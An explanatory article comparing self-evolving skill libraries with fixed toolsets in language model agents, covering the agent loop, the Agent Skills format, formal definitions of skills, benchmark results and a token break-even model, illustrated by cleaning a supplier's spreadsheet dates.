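# Self-Evolving Skill Libraries and Fixed Toolsets in Language Model Agents

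## How a language model agent uses tools and stored skills

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that produces text, works towards a goal over many steps and can act on the world through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that takes arguments and returns a result. In the simplest design, called a fixed toolset, people choose the tools before deployment and the agent cannot change the set. Many agents now also have skills, which are reusable procedures for a class of tasks, written as instructions, code or both. Both people and agents can write skills. A self-evolving skill library is a collection of skills that the agent itself extends, corrects or prunes from experience.

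A small office job can illustrate both designs. Every week a supplier sends a spreadsheet of deliveries with the dates stored as text. The spreadsheet program treats 03/04/2026 as a string of characters, so it sorts 1 December ahead of 2 January, and no formula can count the days between two rows. An agent has to convert the column to real dates before anyone can use the file. It must first find out whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March, for instance by looking for a row such as 17/04/2026, which can only be day-first.

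### The agent loop

The model cannot open the spreadsheet. It can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a structured request, a tool call, which the surrounding software carries out. This software is the harness. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. For the supplier's file the loop runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with a definition of each available tool.
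2. The model emits a tool call, which consists of the name of the code interpreter and a short script that prints the first rows of the file.
3. The harness runs the script and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model: the request, the call and the result. The model then emits another call, perhaps a script that converts the dates, and the cycle repeats until it emits a final answer instead.

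The loop can also stop for other reasons, such as a limit on the length of the reply. Some tools, like Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's own servers. The cycle is the same for these tools, but several rounds can pass before the application receives anything.

### What the model receives about a tool

The model receives a tool's definition and its results, never its code. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a definition needs a name, a description in plain language and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. A definition of a code interpreter could look like this:

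```json
{
  "name": "run_python",
  "description": "Runs a Python script in a sandbox that holds the user's files, and returns whatever the script prints. Use it to inspect, change or calculate from files. The sandbox has no internet access.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "code": {"type": "string", "description": "The script to run"}
    },
    "required": ["code"]
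  }
}
```

The provider's software writes these definitions into the system prompt, the block of text that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises writing at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering when to use it, when not to use it and what it does not return. Anthropic also publishes ready-made schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use these exact schemas, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

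Tools come from many suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), defines how an application connects a model to outside tools and data. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the revision of 28 July 2026, in which the application sends one kind of message to list a server's tools and another to call one. A server may add or drop tools over time, but it must not change the list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A malformed request or an unknown tool name produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom repair. A failure inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format, comes back as an ordinary result with an explanation, so the model can correct its arguments and try again. If the date script crashes on a blank cell, the error message is added to the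 conversation, and the model can write the next script to skip blanks.

### The context window as a budget

Definitions, requests, calls, results and errors have to fit in the context window, the text that a model can draw on when it produces its next words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". Providers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly four characters. The four latest Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* each have a window of 1 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can fill at most 922,000.

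An agent's token use grows quickly because the harness resends the conversation at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and so on, for a total of *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Thirty steps of 5,000 tokens produce a conversation of 150,000 tokens but require the model to process 2.3 million input tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million, that would cost about $23. Caching reduces this to about $4 by charging a tenth of the price for text that the provider has already processed. If a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of all its input.

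A full context window may also make the model's work worse, but this is less clear than many accounts suggest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success fell as tasks grew from 2 to 32 steps, with the context left alone, padded or compressed. With the context left alone, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third (a slope of −0.44 in log-odds). Padding barely changed that slope, but with compression the odds halved with each doubling. The results suggest that the decline comes from the number of dependent steps, and they count against the common practice of cutting old text to save money. In the supplier's file example, cleaning the column in fewer steps is therefore worthwhile even when the window is nearly empty.

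### When the session ends

Suppose the agent finds the day-first rows, writes a script, repairs it after the crash and delivers a clean file. When another file arrives the following week with the same fault, the agent has to work out the fix again. Its model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while the agent works. What it learned about this supplier existed only in the transcript, which the system discarded when the session closed. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of know-how between sessions as a basic weakness of such agents.

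Agents also repeat their failures. In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 three attempts at each of a set of tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of edits to real Excel workbooks. Of the tasks the agent failed at least once, it failed nine in ten on all three attempts. With the smaller Haiku 5.5 on customer service tasks for a simulated bank, the share was about six in ten. The researchers conclude that some repeated failures come from missing instructions rather than missing ability. Another agent can write those instructions, but they help less when the ability is missing.

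The two older remedies are to put the procedure in the system prompt or to retrain the model. In the system prompt, the procedure takes up tokens at every step of every session, including sessions that have nothing to do with spreadsheets. Badhe and colleagues object that retraining is too slow, because the routines agents need depend on tools and office conventions that change more often than models are retrained. If a supplier renamed a column, last month's training would be out of date. A file outside the model avoids both problems, provided that the agent opens it at the right moment.

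### A skill on disk

The most widespread form for such a file is the Agent Skills format. In it a skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one thing inside, a text file with the name SKILL.md, and leaves the author free to add scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. A skill for the supplier's dates could have this layout:

```
clean-supplier-dates/
├── SKILL.md
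└── scripts/
    └── fix_dates.py
```

The SKILL.md file opens with a short header and continues with instructions:

```
---
name: clean-supplier-dates
description: Turns dates stored as text into real dates in the weekly supplier spreadsheet. Use when a supplier's file has dates that will not sort or subtract.
---

1. List the columns whose cells hold dates as text.
2. Find the order of day and month: look for a row whose first or
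   second number is above 12.
3. Run scripts/fix_dates.py with the file, the columns and the order.
4. Count the rows that did not convert and report them. Do not guess.
```

The header must contain a name and a description. The name must match the folder's name and have at most 64 characters, using only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. The description can have at most 1,024 characters. The other fields are optional and include the licence, the software that the skill needs and an experimental field for the tools that it may use without asking for permission. The format does not restrict the instructions, but it recommends numbered steps, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases.

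Nothing in the folder runs by itself. In *SkillsBench*, a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress that a skill needs a harness to put its instructions in front of the model and make its scripts available, because it is neither part of the model's weights nor an executable tool. In the example, the code interpreter still runs the script. The interpreter can also write files, so an agent that solves the date problem in the first week could create this folder itself and use it in the second, as long as the harness keeps the folder and offers it again.

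### Loading in stages

Putting every skill into the context in full would soon cause the same problem as an overlong system prompt. The format therefore has the agent load each skill in stages, which its documentation calls progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the harness loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill. The model reads the body of a SKILL.md file when the task appears to match the skill's description. The specification recommends keeping that body under 5,000 tokens. The agent loads scripts and reference files only when a step needs them.

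Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the sequence for a skill that fills in PDF forms, and the supplier's file would follow the same one. At first, the context holds the system prompt, the descriptions of all installed skills and the user's message. The model calls a tool to read clean-supplier-dates/SKILL.md, which adds the four steps to the context. It then calls the interpreter to run fix_dates.py. Only the script's output has to enter the context, not its code. The stored script also gives the same output for the same file every week, which a model writing a new script each time does not guarantee.

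Li and colleagues found that the SKILL.md files of public skills have a median length of about 1,200 tokens. A harness that loaded a hundred such files whole would use about 120,000 tokens, compared with about 10,000 if it loaded only their descriptions. With a thousand skills, the descriptions alone would fill a tenth of a million-token context window before the user typed anything.

The model decides whether to open a skill file based on a description of one or two sentences. If the description does not match the way a user phrases the task, the model never opens the file, however good its instructions are. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description and recommends stating what the skill does and when to use it, in words that users are likely to type.

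### Adoption and growth

Anthropic introduced the format for its own Claude products in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that support it, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, VS Code, Cursor and Mistral's Vibe. A skill folder written for one of these agents can therefore be used in another, although it does not always help each agent equally.

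Public skills multiplied even faster. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 in a snapshot of January 2026 and 2,014,000 in the newer one used for the current version of their benchmark. Daily additions peaked at 33,692 on 7 April 2026. The larger total combines 1,773,213 skills from marketplaces, 234,896 from GitHub and other direct sources, and 5,891 from partners. The researchers removed duplicates within each source but not between them, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. They could download only 767,430 skills, 38 per cent of the total. The rest included deleted or private repositories and listings with no source to copy.

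The skills the researchers could download are mostly prose. Six in ten consist of a single file, SKILL.md, and Markdown makes up about half of all the files, compared with 7 per cent for Python. They also scored skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average was 6.2 out of 12.

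## What makes a skill library self-evolving

A skill library is self-evolving only when the agent's own experience changes its contents. Installing one of these public skills enlarges the library but does not by itself make it self-evolving. Some notation helps distinguish self-evolving libraries from fixed toolsets and from several designs in between.

### What stays the same and what changes

At each step, an agent observes something, such as the output of a script, and chooses an action from a set *A*. With a fixed toolset, *A* consists of giving a final answer and every call the agent can make to the tools that people chose. The agent's choice depends on the frozen model, *A* and the session history. Only the history changes during a session, and it is not carried into the next one.

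A self-evolving library adds a second changing component, one that outlives the session. Let L(t) be the contents of the library after *t* updates. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, describes how such a library changes with a rule that in simplified form reads:

L(t+1) = Update(L(t), τ, r)

Here τ is the event that triggers an update, such as a failure or the end of a task, and *r* is the signal the system learns from, such as a test result or a written critique. The rule turns τ and *r* into edits. Li distinguishes ten kinds of edit, including adding a skill, refining its text, merging duplicates, pruning, and changing the order in which retrieval ranks skills. Almost no system supports all ten. An edit produces a candidate, which enters the library if it passes the admission test.

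For the supplier's dates, L(0) is empty. After the first file, the agent proposes clean-supplier-dates, which passes its test and becomes the only skill in L(1). The supplier later switches to dates such as 2026-04-03, and the script leaves every row unconverted. The agent then proposes a version that also reads year-first dates. If this version handles both the old files and the new one, it replaces the old version in L(2). Otherwise, the library keeps the old version. The set *A* stays the same throughout because the code interpreter runs both scripts, so a self-evolving library can work with a fixed toolset.

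A skill library is self-evolving if the system changes the stored skills, not just which ones it retrieves. As Li puts it, "Retrieval changes the context; dynamic update changes the store." An agent may open a different skill for every task for a year without its library evolving. A system that adds a skill after every task without checking any of them does have a self-evolving library, although that library may soon fill with poor skills.

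### The four parts of a skill

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 papers, gives the most explicit definition of a skill, S = (C, π, T, R). The definition refers to the agent's observations O, its goals G, the history H of what it has seen and done, its actions A, and the library Σ.

- C: O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. Given an observation and a goal, it returns 1 if the skill fits. For the date skill it returns 1 when a supplier's file has dates stored as text and the user needs to sort or subtract them.
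- π: O × H → A ∪ Σ is the executable policy. It maps the latest observation and the history to the next action or to another skill. In the example it consists of the four numbered steps and fix_dates.py.
- T: O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded. The date skill finishes when the agent has reported how many rows did not convert.
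- R = (name, parameters, return type) is the interface. Here the name is clean-supplier-dates, the parameters are the file, the columns and the order of day and month, and the result is a converted file with a count of failures.

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by removing them one at a time. Without C, nothing determines when the skill applies. Without T, a second skill that calls the first has no signal to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill. Without π, only a label is left.

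A folder in the Agent Skills format fits this scheme loosely. The description plays the part of C, but the model judges it by reading, so the same request may open the skill on one day and not on the next. The format requires neither a termination condition nor a declared result, and the author has to write both into the instructions. The policy is the hardest part to match, because prose does not map observations to actions until a model reads it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, a system that writes and tests skills, use a formula that allows for this:

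aₜ ~ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, S)

A model with weights θ samples its next action aₜ from a distribution conditioned on the history hₜ and the skill S. Unlike a stored script, the same instructions can therefore lead to different behaviour in different models.

Researchers also disagree about where a tool ends and a skill begins. Jiang and colleagues treat a tool as a single operation with no decisions inside it, and a skill as something that adds conditions, a sequence of steps and a stopping point. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by packaging. A tool is one self-contained function and a skill is a bundle of several files, so fix_dates.py on its own would be a tool. Li distinguishes them by how the procedure came about and what happens to it later, so the same Python function is a tool if someone outside supplies it and a skill if the agent proposes, revises and maintains it. Li's criterion suits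 the question of whether a library evolves, but nobody can apply it just by reading the file.

### Options in reinforcement learning

Three of the four parts come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard model every action lasts one step. Opening a door takes many steps, and Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option to cover such cases. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

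- I ⊆ S is the initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option. (S here is the set of all states, not a skill.)
- π: S × A → [0, 1] is the policy that the agent follows while the option runs.
- β: S⁺ → [0, 1] gives the probability that the option stops in each state. S⁺ is S plus the final state of a task, if there is one.

In their example, an option named open-the-door can start wherever a door is present. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. After each action, β determines whether the option stops or continues. Once the door is open, the option ends and the agent chooses again.

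A primitive action is an option that lasts exactly one step, with β = 1 everywhere. The agent can therefore use the same planning and learning methods to choose between single-step actions and longer options. Because every option has a defined end, the agent can also run two in sequence and treat the pair as a new option. The options framework is still the most widely used one for actions that extend over time, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

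C in the definition of a skill corresponds to I in the definition of an option, and T corresponds to β. Jiang and colleagues added R because a reinforcement learner's higher-level policy selects options implicitly, whereas a language model or another program has to call a skill by name. They also let T depend on the history. Sutton and colleagues needed a wider class of options for this, which they called semi-Markov. Even a time limit requires a semi-Markov option, because the current state alone does not show how long the option has been running.

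Improving a stored procedure from experience is also older than language model agents. Sutton and colleagues proposed subgoals as a way to improve existing options and learn new ones. Li argues that the new part is that agents store text or code that people can read, edit after deployment and pass on. For libraries that change, Li adds a time index to the definition of a skill, along with three fields that record how the skill can be edited, how it can be checked and which version it replaced. For the date skill, these could be a text patch, two old supplier files with known answers, and a note that version 2 replaced version 1. If version 2 later misreads a third supplier's files, someone can use the note to find the version to restore.

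### Six things that papers call a skill

Even with a definition in hand, a reader of this literature has to check what a given paper stores. Li found that researchers use "skill" for at least six different kinds of artifact. The supplier's dates could produce all of them:

| Kind of artifact | Example for the supplier's dates | How a system can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Executable code | The function in fix_dates.py | Run tests |
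| Lesson in plain language | "This supplier writes the day first" | Indirectly, by later success |
| SKILL.md package | The folder clean-supplier-dates | Tests for the code, a judge or held-out tasks for the text |
| Change to model weights | An adapter trained on supplier files | Probe the model's behaviour |
| Memory of an episode | The transcript of the first repair | Indirectly, by later success |
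| Capability label | "Spreadsheet specialist" in a list of agents | No check available |

Li treats the first four as skills proper and the last two as boundary cases. A transcript, for example, becomes a skill only if an agent can call it. Weight changes fall outside the case of a frozen model, and they work only with compatible base models. These differences limit how far a result in one paper applies to another. Evidence that tests keep a library of functions reliable, as in the Minecraft agent Voyager, is of little use for judging a library of one-sentence lessons that no test can run. Li therefore does not rank systems from different papers unless they share a harness.

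### Three questions to ask of any system

Claims that an agent "learns" or "evolves" often fail to distinguish who writes the procedures, whether they persist after the task, and whether outcomes change them. These questions need separate answers for the programming agent that *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as evolving "on the fly". The agent writes its own tools while it repairs a piece of software.

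| Case | Who writes the procedures? | Do they persist after the task? | Do outcomes change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written library that never changes | People | Yes | No |
| Tool catalogue that vendors enlarge | Vendors | Yes | Not the agent's outcomes |
| Live-SWE-agent | The agent | No | Only during the task |
| Fully self-evolving library | The agent, perhaps starting from expert-written skills | Yes | Yes |

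The agent can do more as the vendor's catalogue grows, but the vendor adds tools regardless of this agent's failures. A new date-conversion tool would arrive even if the agent had never failed on a date. Li calls such additions "exogenous releases" and classes a library that changes only through them as static. A library is harder to classify if a person reads the agent's failure logs each Friday and corrects the skills. Li lists user edits among the possible triggers and so would call this library dynamic, but it is not self-evolving in the strict sense because the person, rather than the agent, learns from the failures.

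Live-SWE-agent starts with only a shell, through which it can run any command. Xia and colleagues built it by making two small changes to an existing agent. They added instructions to the first prompt on how to write a script and use it as a tool, and a message after every step asking whether a new tool would help. On one issue in a library catalogue program, the agent wrote a script that prints MARC files, a format for bibliographic records, in readable form. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31 without tool creation, 32 when only the first prompt suggested it and 38 with the reminder after every step. On all 500 problems the gain was smaller, from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. The smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, fell from 44 to 14 per cent on the 50 problems because it often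 got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues discard the evolved Live-SWE-agent after each task and leave saving useful tools as skills to future work. The agent starts the next issue with only the shell, even if the issue comes from the same program and involves the same MARC files. Li's survey nevertheless lists Live-SWE-agent among its executable skill systems. Live-SWE-agent fails the persistence test because no L(t) outlives a task. Strictly speaking, it even has a fixed toolset, since every script it writes runs through the shell it had at the start.

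### CASCADE and the move to "skill acquisition"

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *CASCADE* that agents were ready to move from "LLM + tool use" to "LLM + skill acquisition". They compared this to humans moving from using found objects to accumulating and passing on techniques. Their system does research tasks in materials science and chemistry. An earlier version, *SkillPuzzler*, made the same argument. Its system used four specialised agents and 15 general-purpose tools, and reached 96.7 per cent on 74 tasks with OpenAI's o3 model.

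In CASCADE a coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, receives the scientist's question and searches a memory of earlier solutions, preferences and experience. If the question is simple or a stored solution fits, it writes and runs the code itself. Otherwise, or if that code fails, it hands the question to a group of agents called DeepSolver, which works in four steps:

1. A Solution Researcher searches the web, extracts code examples from the pages it finds and drafts a program.
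2. A Code Agent installs the required software, runs the program once and decides whether it needs debugging.
3. If it does, three Debug Agents work in parallel. They may inspect the source code of a software package, probe the running program or search for documentation.
4. An Output Processor compares the results and prepares the answer.

When the user marks an answer as satisfactory, the system can save what it learned. A language model extracts the main points into the memory, and the system also keeps a verbatim copy. This is an update rule in Li's sense, with the user's approval as both trigger and signal. The system has a fixed set of 16 tools, including web search, code execution and the two memory functions, and none is specific to chemistry.

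Huang and colleagues tested DeepSolver on SciSkillBench, their benchmark of 116 tasks. One easy task asks for the energy needed to split a nitrogen molecule into atoms, calculated with a named software package. They ran every task three times and compared the final answers with known values. With GPT-5 the results were:

| Configuration | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, one run, no search or debugging | 35.4% | 240 s |
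| Ordinary web search and debugging | 89.7% | 504 s |
| DeepSolver without its self-reflection and debugging tools | 62.6% | 521 s |
| DeepSolver without web search | 85.4% | 505 s |
| Full DeepSolver | 93.3% | 588 s |

The paper's abstract compares a score of 93.3 per cent with 35.4 per cent "without evolution mechanisms". Ordinary search and debugging account for 54 percentage points of the 58-point difference, and DeepSolver's design accounts for fewer than four. The design mattered more for weaker models. Across the nine models compared, it beat search and debugging by 17.5 points on average, and GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 45.7 to 72.8 per cent.

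None of these figures measures accumulation, because Huang and colleagues switched off all memory tools for every system in the benchmark. They also ran each attempt in a separate process and cleared the extracted code and temporary files left by the previous one, so the agent began its last task with no more stored experience than its first. The answers to the three questions are therefore the same as for Live-SWE-agent: the agent wrote the procedures, nothing persisted, and outcomes changed the code only within a task. The result is good evidence that agents should be able to search, run code and debug it, and a fixed toolset can provide all three.

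One demonstration shows CASCADE using memory to calculate the voltage of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. In the first conversation, the scientist corrected the agent twice: it had to build the lithium-free structure by removing lithium from the original crystal instead of fetching a structure from a database, and it had to choose the structure with half its lithium removed by a specified procedure instead of removing atoms at random. CASCADE stored this experience. In a new conversation, it retrieved the method, applied it to four models that predict atomic energies, calculated a further voltage range and reproduced the style of two figures from a published article.

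The demonstration shows that an agent can carry a correction from one conversation to the next and apply it to a wider problem. It does not show how often this works or how much it helps, because Huang and colleagues report neither a success rate nor a comparison run without the memory. The human scientist also supplied the two most important corrections. Li's survey cites CASCADE as evidence that consolidating a library works better than letting it grow, but all 46 configurations in the benchmark ran without memory. A test of accumulation has to present related tasks in order and preserve what the agent stores from one task to the next, as *ContinualSkillBench* does with five domains of 100 linked subtasks each.

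## The arguments for a fixed toolset and for a growing library

Live-SWE-agent and the benchmarked version of CASCADE kept nothing between tasks, so their scores don't show whether the benefits of a growing library outweigh its drawbacks. The question is older than language models, and most arguments on either side have serious counterarguments.

### The case for a growing library

An agent without a library has to make the same discovery many times. With the weekly supplier file, it has to work out the order of day and month every week, and it could get it wrong each time. Jiang and colleagues add that a procedure that has worked in several settings should be more reliable than a plan the agent improvises, just as a tested library function is more reliable than fresh code.

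Rediscovering a solution can take little effort, however, and saved code is not always better than new code. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell and a folder that persisted between tasks, and the prompt encouraged them to save useful programs there and call them later. Over the 174 tasks of TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 saved 21 programs and reused 12 of them in later tasks. Calls to saved programs succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for newly written commands. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 83.7 and 88.3 per cent. The agents chose what to save and the tasks varied widely, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a library whose entries are tested and used for a task that recurs every week.

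Designers also cannot foresee every task, or every fault in their own tools. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang et al., 2026) describes a table extractor that shifts its output by one column when a table has merged headers. If nobody can change the extractor, every skill that uses it needs its own correction. In the paper's example, three skills contain the same workaround, and the model has to read and apply it each time. The SkillSmith system lets the agent repair the tool, or turn logic that several skills share into a new tool. Over six days on WildClawBench, it kept improving after a system with evolving skills and fixed tools had levelled off. Defenders of a fixed toolset can accept this and reply that an agent with a shell can write its own extractor as soon as the supplied one fails. The argument therefore applies more to a short list of narrow tools than to one general tool.

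A library also stores what an agent has learned in a form that people can inspect and give to a different model without retraining. A company that changes its model provider may lose its fine-tuned weights but keeps its skill folders. The skills can be quite general, too. *SkillOpt* (2026) describes a system that optimises a skill file by trial and revision, and the example rules it learned named no particular question, file or entity.

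Even so, a skill may suit one model better than another. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), a teacher model wrote two skill libraries for a student model, but tailored only one to that student. All six skills in the tailored library concerned how to work, such as batching a restocking loop so that the student stayed within its step limit. In the untailored library, three of the five skills concerned the content of the task, such as restocking to the exact threshold.

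### The case for a fixed toolset

A shell can already run any procedure that a skill could encode, so a capable model may need nothing else. The best-known test of this idea is mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is the Bash shell. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models on the same harness. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 per cent of the 500 problems with this harness and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4 per cent for $0.10 per problem. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum. The leading scores are more than 20 points above what Live-SWE-agent reached with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these models were not told to make tools.

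Richer harnesses also did no better with the same model. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 per cent of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. But the commercial products were cheaper. Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 per problem in Claude Code and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent.

The one-tool design has spread beyond programming. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses a version called mini-agent for other kinds of task, and Mak and colleagues tested a shell on office work. Besides TheAgentCompany, they used APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They compared a shell with typed tools, which are functions with declared arguments, and with programs that could call only those typed tools. With Opus 4.8 the scores and estimated costs per task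 were:

| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called one at a time | 44.9%, $1.20 | 41.1%, $0.73 |
| Programs limited to the typed tools | 52.9%, $0.64 | 40.1%, $0.61 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 47.2%, $0.60 |
| Shell alone | 69.4%, $0.37 | 48.5%, $0.48 |
| Shell and a folder of self-written tools | 67.1%, $0.35 | 46.9%, $0.50 |

The shell alone also beat typed tools with GPT-5.5. One shell call can chain several commands, whereas an agent with typed tools usually needs a call for each. TheAgentCompany has no tool catalogue of its own, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools, and a better catalogue might have narrowed the gap. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own typed tools, the shell's lead was much smaller. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* reports a similar change to the software company's internal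 agent for writing database queries. Vercel replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with Bash, and in the company's own test the success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

A shell is enough only for a model that uses it well. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models with and without ready-made tools for reading, editing and searching files. The tools helped the models that were weak at Bash, while the models that were good at Bash worked effectively without them at much lower cost. The software around the shell, called the harness, also matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found differences between harnesses well above the standard errors of most scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

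A more basic reply is that being able to run a procedure is different from knowing which one to run. An agent can use a shell to convert the supplier's dates, but the shell has no record that this supplier writes the day first. In SWE-bench, an agent starts each problem afresh and is given the code it needs. A score of 97 per cent shows that models can do without stored skills there, but it is weak evidence about work that depends on local knowledge.

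Defenders of fixed toolsets also value predictability. A team can test a small set of tools once and then know what the agent can do, whereas a library that has been updated a hundred times is no longer the system the team tested. This argument applies to a closed catalogue but not to a shell, which runs arbitrary code, so the two main arguments for a fixed toolset recommend different toolsets. In the table, Opus 4.8 scored 16.5 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 8.4 lower on APEX-Agents when restricted to programs over the catalogue than when given the shell. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an organisation can isolate the code it runs, and the catalogue where security or compliance rules demand one. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, adds that products invest in safety, error recovery and support for custom tools, none of which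 SWE-bench rewards.

Stored advice may also become unnecessary as models improve. Fan and colleagues found that a planning scaffold, which made models maintain an explicit list of steps, raised the success of weaker models, but for stronger ones it mainly cut cost and hardly changed accuracy. Skills that teach general techniques, such as debugging, could become unnecessary in the same way. However, even a better model will need to be given, or find out again, details such as how a particular supplier writes dates.

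Finally, someone has to maintain everything that the library stores. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the resulting maintenance burden "skill technical debt", after the software term for shortcuts that cause work later. Fixed tools need upkeep too, and Vercel removed its specialised tools partly because they required constant maintenance. A shell largely avoids the problem because other people maintain it, whereas a growing library has to be useful enough to justify the work of maintaining it.

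### Two readings of the bitter lesson

Both sides appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where methods based on human knowledge did well for a time, until search and learning overtook them as computation became cheaper.

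Defenders of a fixed toolset see a skill library as the latest example of built-in knowledge, since a skill records how a person or an earlier model thought a task should be done. Sutton wrote that such knowledge "always helps in the short term" but that its benefits later plateau and it can hold back progress. On this view, developers should work on stronger models and give them one general tool.

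Defenders of a growing library cite the end of Sutton's essay. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and advised researchers to build in only the methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity. Defenders argue that, unlike tools people chose in advance, which contain human discoveries, a library that the agent writes and corrects comes from its own search and learning.

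Sutton's essay counts more clearly against expert-written skills than against self-written ones. Its force against self-written skills depends on whether a library keeps improving as computation grows. Training a larger model is also a form of learning, and it uses far more computation than an agent uses to write its notes, which favours the minimal design for general techniques. But training is a poor way to learn the order in which one supplier writes dates, a detail that belongs to what Sutton calls the "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world". Sutton was also writing about decades of research, and a firm that needs clean spreadsheets this quarter can reasonably take the short-term gain from skills.

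### Reuse as an investment

A skill costs tokens at the start and may save tokens later. *SkillOpt* presents the cost of optimising a skill in these terms, as something the developer pays once, after which the agent carries only a short text. A simple model shows when the investment pays off. Let

- *B* be the tokens spent on writing and testing the skill,
- *s* the tokens saved each time the agent uses it,
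- *d* the tokens its description adds to every task,
- *p* the share of tasks for which the skill is relevant, and
- *q* the share of those tasks in which the agent chooses it.

An average task then saves *pqs* tokens and costs *d*, so after *N* tasks the net gain is *N*(*pqs* − *d*) − *B*. The skill has paid for itself once this is positive:

N > B / (pqs − d), provided that pqs > d

A hypothetical skill takes 60,000 tokens to write and test and saves 8,000 per use. Its description adds 100 tokens to every task. The skill is relevant in 5 per cent of tasks, and the agent chooses it in 60 per cent of those. The net saving is 0.05 × 0.6 × 8,000 − 100 = 140 tokens per task, so the skill saves as many tokens as it took to create after 60,000 / 140, or about 430 tasks. By then the agent has used it about 13 times. If the description took up no tokens, eight uses would have been enough.

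If the skill is relevant in only 2 per cent of tasks, it saves 96 tokens per task but its description uses 100, so it never breaks even. To break even, it must be relevant in more than *p* = *d*/(*qs*) of tasks, or about 2.1 per cent here. This threshold does not depend on *B*, so using fewer tokens to write a rarely relevant skill cannot make it break even. A better description can help a great deal. If the agent chose the skill in 90 per cent of the relevant tasks instead of 60, the 5 per cent case would break even after about 230 tasks.

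The same kind of accounting applies to moving logic from skills into tools. Suppose *k* skills each contain the same *m* tokens of instructions. Wei and colleagues show that a shared tool saves context when *m* > *a* + *i*/*k*, where *a* is the length of the call that stays in each skill and *i* is the length of the tool's interface description. With 400 tokens of shared instructions, 30 for the call and 150 for the interface, a tool shared by three skills would save 320 tokens per skill.

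The break-even model leaves out a skill's effect on task success and the tokens spent on repairs. A skill that turns a failure into a success can be worth far more than the tokens it saves, and a misleading skill can cause failures that outweigh any savings. If the supplier changes its format every 200 tasks and each repair takes as many tokens as writing the original skill, the skill in the example never breaks even.

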